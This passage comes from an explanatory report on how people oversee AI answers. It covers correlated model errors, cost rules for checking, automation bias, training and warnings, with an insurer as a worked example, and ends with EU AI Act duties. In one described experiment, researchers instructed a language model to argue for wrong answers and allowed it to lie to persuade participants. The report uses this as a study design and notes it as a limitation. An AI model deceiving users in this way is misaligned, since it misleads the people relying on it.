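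Results from other tasks are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Kelly and colleagues tested four versions of a spatial puzzle, and 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but rarely failed the other three.

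A larger panel adds surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. If $k$ models' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, their votes are worth about as much as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.2. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, compared with about 63% for the other items. Agreement is therefore useful evidence, but far from the near-certainty that nine independent judges would provide.

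Choosing a model from another family to check the first model's answers may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open models by reading their judgements from their internal activity. With one method, pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, and pairs from the same family 9.8%. With another method, the figures were 8.9% for different families and 8.4% for the same family. The second model's accuracy mattered as well as its independence.

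The insurer can still use a second model to find answers that need a closer look. Giving that model the policy document should make the check more independent, because the model can compare the answer with the text instead of relying on what it learned in training. The insurer can also ask whether the policy covers a claim and, separately, whether it excludes the claim. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them. Consistent answers don't prove that the model is right, since it can be wrong about both questions without contradicting itself.

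### When is a check worth its cost?

An organisation should check an answer if

$$p \times L \times c > k,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the answer is wrong, $L$ is the cost of using a wrong answer, $c$ is the share of errors that the check catches, and $k$ is the cost of the check.

Suppose a wrong decision costs £1,000, and an expert charges £250 per claim and catches 90% of errors. The table applies the rule to the insurer's assistant, using the error rates found earlier.

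| | Error rate | Expected saving | Cost of check | Net result per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 26% | £234 | £250 | −£16 |
| Home claims | 20% | £180 | £250 | −£70 |
| Farm claims | 40% | £360 | £250 | +£110 |

An insurer that knew only the average would check nothing, because it would lose £3,200 by checking all 200 claims in the earlier sample. It would gain £6,600 if it checked only the 60 farm claims.

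A cheaper check can change the decision again. Suppose an employee can look up the relevant clause for £20 and catch 60% of errors. The lookup is worthwhile for both kinds of claim and cuts the error rate for farm claims from 40% to 16%. The expert would then save an expected £144 on each farm claim, which is less than her fee. If a wrong farm decision cost £2,000, she would save £288 and would again be worth hiring. This assumes she still catches 90% of the remaining errors, which may be harder to spot.

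When an organisation estimates the harm from an error, it should include harm to other people. If the insurer refuses a farmer's valid claim, the farmer may lose thousands of pounds while the insurer saves money. If the insurer counts only its own losses when it applies the rule, it will skip the checks that its customers need most. The organisation should also measure $c$, for instance by planting errors, because Deloitte's staff reviewed the output and still missed some mistakes.

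### When reviewers make answers worse

A reviewer can replace a right answer with a wrong one. If reviewers correct a share $c$ of wrong answers and spoil a share $f$ of right ones, review raises accuracy only when

$$p\,c > (1-p)\,f.$$

The insurer's staff corrected 16 of 52 wrong answers and changed 8 of 148 right ones to wrong ones, so their review raised accuracy overall. At the same rates, review would lower the accuracy of a 98% accurate assistant to about 93%. It would lower accuracy for any assistant that was more than about 85% accurate. Real staff might learn to overrule a better assistant less often.

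There is evidence that people using a strong model can be less accurate than the model alone. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Help from AI raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points. But according to Antipov's (2026) account of the study, *Дуракам тоже выдали ИИ*, GPT-4o alone was right on 88.4% of the questions, while people using it were right on 85.1%. People gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. With the smaller model, there was no clear difference between the model alone and people using it.

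The participants were ordinary users with their own initial opinions, so the result may not apply to professionals who have the source documents. It is still a reason to distinguish a reviewer who disagrees from one who has found a contradiction. The insurer could let staff overrule the assistant only if they can point to a clause or a calculation, and send other disagreements to a second person. Staff should then overrule fewer right answers, though they might also accept more wrong ones.

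Kong and colleagues also describe how agreement with an AI can mislead. If a user and an AI rely on the same textbook, the AI's agreement adds little evidence, but the user may treat it as independent confirmation. This part of their argument rests mainly on a mathematical model, because the experiment could measure the effect only weakly.

People are most useful as reviewers where their weaknesses differ from the model's. On the questions that Kelly and colleagues wrote, people were most accurate on pictures and least accurate on mathematical tasks, while the models showed the reverse. The value of review also depends on the subgroup. An assistant that is right on 98% of all claims may be right on only 60% of farm claims, where the insurer's staff would raise accuracy by about nine points even without changing their present habits.

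### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Its duties for uses such as hiring begin in December 2027. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

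The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 does not require a person to check every output, and it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Knowing about automation bias may not help reviewers much by itself, since people in the hiring experiment followed biased advice even when they rated its quality as poor. An employer that wants its reviewers to catch errors will also have to give them the original applications, enough time to read them and the authority to reject a recommendation.

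## Do training, warnings and feedback improve users' judgement?

Reviewers who have the original documents and enough time still need to recognise which answers are wrong. Training, warnings and feedback can make people accept fewer wrong answers, but sometimes only because they become suspicious of every answer. An organisation can check for this by also counting how many right answers people accept.

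The insurer's staff accepted 95% of their assistant's right answers and 69% of its wrong ones. The table compares two hypothetical courses that each reduce acceptance of wrong answers by 20 percentage points.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final decisions right | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 95% | 69% | 78% | 0.63 |
| After a course that improves judgement | 95% | 49% | 83% | 0.73 |
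| After a course that only spreads distrust | 75% | 49% | 68% | 0.63 |

An employer that counted only the AI errors that staff accepted would rate the two courses equally, although one leaves staff making worse decisions than before. Many experiments can't distinguish better judgement from general distrust, because their AI was always wrong or because they report only an overall score.

### AI literacy courses

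AI literacy is the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way, including an understanding of its risks. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received advice without errors, while the other received advice into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed advice had significantly lower scores for diagnostic reasoning.

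Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians immune to bad advice. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Experience with AI doesn't seem to protect clinicians much from its errors either. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), wrong AI advice lowered accuracy from 64% to 55% among clinicians with AI experience and from 65% to 55% among those without.

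Experience with the task itself helps more. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

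People who know more about AI may be worse at judging their own results. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026), Fernandes and colleagues had people solve 20 logic problems with ChatGPT's help. On average, participants overestimated their score by four points, and those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. This is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that a literacy course would make anyone overconfident, but it is a reason not to treat a high score on a literacy test as evidence of good judgement.

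Some training happens inside the tool. Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026) describes an image generator that comments on users' requests. When a user asked for beautiful girls in a forest, it warned that the request defined female beauty by appearance and suggested "enchanting individuals" instead. In an experiment with 344 people, those who received coaching reported more awareness of bias than those who did not. They also felt better able to adjust their trust to the system's reliability, but the researchers did not compare that trust with the system's actual results.

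The coaching also frustrated people. In one case, the tool warned about a request for "a cute toad". People who see warnings about harmless requests may learn to ignore the useful ones.

A short exercise can change decisions without improving judgement, as the implicit association test may have done in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment.

### Warnings and verification buttons

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is the same for right and wrong answers, so users can't use it to decide which ones to doubt. At best, it leads them to check the answers and find out for themselves which are wrong.

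An experiment on health advice supports this distinction. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask one question of a chatbot that gave false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The researchers varied how conversational the chatbot was. They also varied whether participants saw a small warning icon, a verification button they had to click to continue, an optional verification button, or none of these.

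People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. The icon alone was not enough to counter this. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of people checked when it was optional.

People who chose to check may already have been more sceptical, which would exaggerate the effect of the optional button. The chatbot was always wrong, so the experiment also can't show whether the button would have preserved trust in a correct answer. A good verification tool should preserve that trust, because it gives different results for supported and unsupported claims.

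Other warnings have had mixed results. Vicente and Matute found in 2026 that warning people beforehand about AI errors reduced how much of the AI's bias they learned. But when Greubel and colleagues told people that a chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their decision, the chatbot's influence did not measurably change.

A source that seems to support the answer can make people less careful. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model. Using the model raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. They also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer. The table covers cases where the physician and the model gave different answers and one of them was right.

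| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Kept their own right answer when the model was wrong | 92% | 35% |
| Average of the two (AUC) | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The physicians were much more willing to follow the model when a source supported its answer, but they were no better at choosing when to follow it. The researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with supporting sources may have differed in other ways. Even so, an organisation that teaches staff to open the cited page should also teach them that a page can appear to support a wrong answer.

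A warning could instead depend on the individual answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light beside each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

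The lights gave these physicians extra information, so the result doesn't mean their own judgement improved. The overall score also doesn't show whether they rejected more wrong advice or accepted more right advice. Half the recommendations were wrong, so ignoring ChatGPT more often could also have raised the score.

A system can also withhold its most doubtful answers. In the experiment on selective prediction, on cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians were right 63% of the time when they worked alone, 53% when they saw its advice, and 62% when the system withheld uncertain advice. But withholding advice increased false negatives, where clinicians miss a condition the patient has. A user may take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

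### Answering first

Another approach is to make users think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants rated the most effective designs lowest, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

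Answering first gives people something to compare with the AI's answer, but in later experiments many still abandoned a right answer. The physicians in the study of cited sources and the participants in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment on confidence labels all answered alone first. In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice still changed some right answers. Neither study compared this order with showing the advice immediately, so answering first may have helped without removing the problem.

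The designs of 2021 also used brief suggestions. A chatbot can argue with the user, and its arguments make a large difference.

### Learning whether the advice was right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people learn from an adviser's record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

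The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In the first four conversations, it was always right ("helpful"), right half the time ("mixed") or never right ("unhelpful"). In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others received no feedback.

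The table shows how often participants adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and participants | Question in the fifth conversation | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | One they had right and were sure about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
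| 3 (420 students) | One they had right and were sure about | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (US adults) | One they were sure about | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The figures for the third experiment cover only people who had a conversation. Others saw a one-line hint, which persuaded far fewer of them.

With feedback, people relied much less on a model that had been wrong four times than on one that had been right four times. Without feedback, there was no clear difference in how much they relied on each, as the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Initial trust was also high. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with the model in their first conversation switched to its answer, even though it had no track record yet.

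People learned from feedback how much to trust the model, not how to judge an answer. In the third experiment, the model's fifth answer was always wrong, and participants had been 95% sure of the right one on average. The 67% were therefore people who gave up a right answer because a previously reliable model contradicted it. Averaged over the helpful and unhelpful models, participants accepted the wrong answer 44% of the time with feedback and 43% without it. Feedback made people with the unhelpful model less likely to accept the wrong answer, and seems to have made those with the helpful model more likely to accept it.

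It is reasonable to trust an adviser that has been right four times out of four, but its record on one kind of question doesn't always apply to another. If the insurer's staff received feedback only on home claims, where the assistant does well, they might become more likely to accept its mistakes on farm claims.

People were only slightly better than chance at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the participant and model disagreed and the model's record gave no clue to who was right. People accepted 81% of right answers and 71% of wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.55 (0.5 is chance). The gap between these acceptance rates was about one percentage point among people who were initially 50% sure of their own answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% sure.

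Participants who said they knew more about a subject answered more questions correctly but were no harder to mislead. Those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Some people noticed errors without acting on them. In the second experiment, participants who received no feedback thought the helpful model had been wrong less often than the unhelpful one, but followed both equally.

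Shaw and Nave's results were more encouraging. People who received payment and immediate feedback were better at telling ChatGPT's right advice from its wrong advice than people who received neither. The puzzles in this study all had the same kind of tempting wrong answer, so people may have learned what an error looked like. Jones and colleagues used questions that had less in common. Feedback may improve judgement mainly when errors share a feature users can recognise.

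### People and models as advisers

In the fourth experiment, some participants had another person as their adviser instead of the language model. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to the model recognised it as an AI.

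A good record helped the model much more than it helped human advisers. The model persuaded 55% of participants in the fifth conversation when it had been right in two of the first four, and 90% when it had been right in all four. Human advisers persuaded 45% with a mixed record and 51% with a perfect one, a difference that could be due to chance.

The human advisers were ordinary participants, not experts, and they argued against their own original answer in 48% of conversations. Even when their assigned answer was right, 35% of their conversations contained false statements, compared with 5% of the model's. People therefore had good reason to find them less convincing than the model, and the comparison doesn't show that employees would trust a chatbot more than a knowledgeable colleague.

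Other features of the experiments limit how far their results apply to ordinary work. The questions were so hard that people who tried them in advance got only 47% right, about the same as guessing. Participants had five short conversations in one session rather than using the model for months. The researchers instructed the model to persuade people and allowed it to lie, whereas an office AI assistant's mistakes are usually unintentional. Participants also earned nothing for correct answers, although in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments payment only partly reduced reliance on a wrong AI.

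### When the truth arrives late or never

The feedback in these experiments was immediate and always correct, but in hiring and lending it is often late or missing. The results without feedback suggest that users' trust in a system in such workplaces may stay near its starting level, even if the system is often wrong.

Even when users see outcomes, they often see too few to learn from. Suppose a recruiter hires ten people a year on a system's advice, and each has a 40% chance of proving unsuitable. There is a one in six chance that she will see two or fewer bad hires in a year, and a system that was wrong only 20% of the time would lead to two on average. A bad hire can also have causes unrelated to the advice, such as a poor manager.

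An organisation in this position has to create its own feedback. It can ask experts to decide a sample of cases within days, let staff practise on old cases with known outcomes, or plant known errors and correct them immediately. For applicants the employer rejected, experts can at least judge whether the system read the application correctly.

### A course for the insurer's staff

The evidence favours practice over lectures. The insurer could build a course from 40 closed claims, 20 for homes and 20 for farms, and the answers its assistant gave on them. For each claim, an employee makes her own decision, reads the assistant's answer, estimates the probability that it is right, and makes a final decision. She immediately learns what the experts decided and which clause decided the claim.

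The trainer could start by working through a few failures, such as a farm claim that the assistant refused because it had applied a clause from the home policy. Showing only failures could spread distrust. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 31% of users reported a significant loss of trust because of hallucinations. Some apparently lost trust during the survey, after reading a single example, and one wrote that every answer AI had ever given now felt insecure. The trainer should therefore show correct answers beside the wrong ones and explain how to tell them apart.

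Practice alone is a slow way to discover a subgroup on which an assistant is less accurate. The assistant is right on 80% of home claims and 60% of farm claims. An employee who practises on five of each has a 36% chance of seeing it do at least as well on farm claims as on home claims. With 20 of each, the chance is still 11%. The trainer should tell staff both accuracy rates and use the practice to show what the farm errors look like.

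| Part of the course | Evidence for it | What is untested |
|---|---|---|
| Worked failures from the staff's own tasks | Users report more caution after they encounter errors | Whether they recognise new errors or just trust everything less |
| Practice with immediate answers | Experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Jones and colleagues | Whether the benefit lasts beyond one session and carries over to work |
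| Accuracy rates for weak subgroups | Knowing them would improve calibration if staff used them | Whether staff do use them |
| Deciding before seeing the answer | Less overreliance in the 2021 experiment | How much it helps against a persuasive chatbot |

No trial has tested the whole combination. The insurer could run its own trial by giving the course to a random half of its staff. A month later, it could compare how often each half accepts right and wrong answers on new claims. The other half could take the course afterwards if it works. A questionnaire about how careful people feel would not replace this comparison, as the study of prompt coaching shows.

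### The EU's AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop AI systems, and organisations that use them at work, to support the AI literacy of their staff and of contractors who operate AI on their behalf. This duty has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission said national authorities would enforce it from 3 August 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*.

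The EU weakened its AI literacy duty in July 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The change took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) stresses that the measures are still mandatory.

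An organisation must still take account of its staff's knowledge and experience, the setting in which they use the system, and the people it affects. The duty applies to a small office that uses only a chatbot as well as to a bank that scores borrowers. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that the law does not require a particular course, a certificate or an AI officer.

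The regulator recommends that organisations record what each course covered, how long it lasted and who took part, and regularly evaluate whether it met its goals. A lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if it causes harm. The regulator suggests starting with the history and basic concepts of AI, then covering technical and legal questions, and ending with training for particular roles. Practice on closed claims would fit the last stage, and the results would give the insurer a better record than an attendance list.
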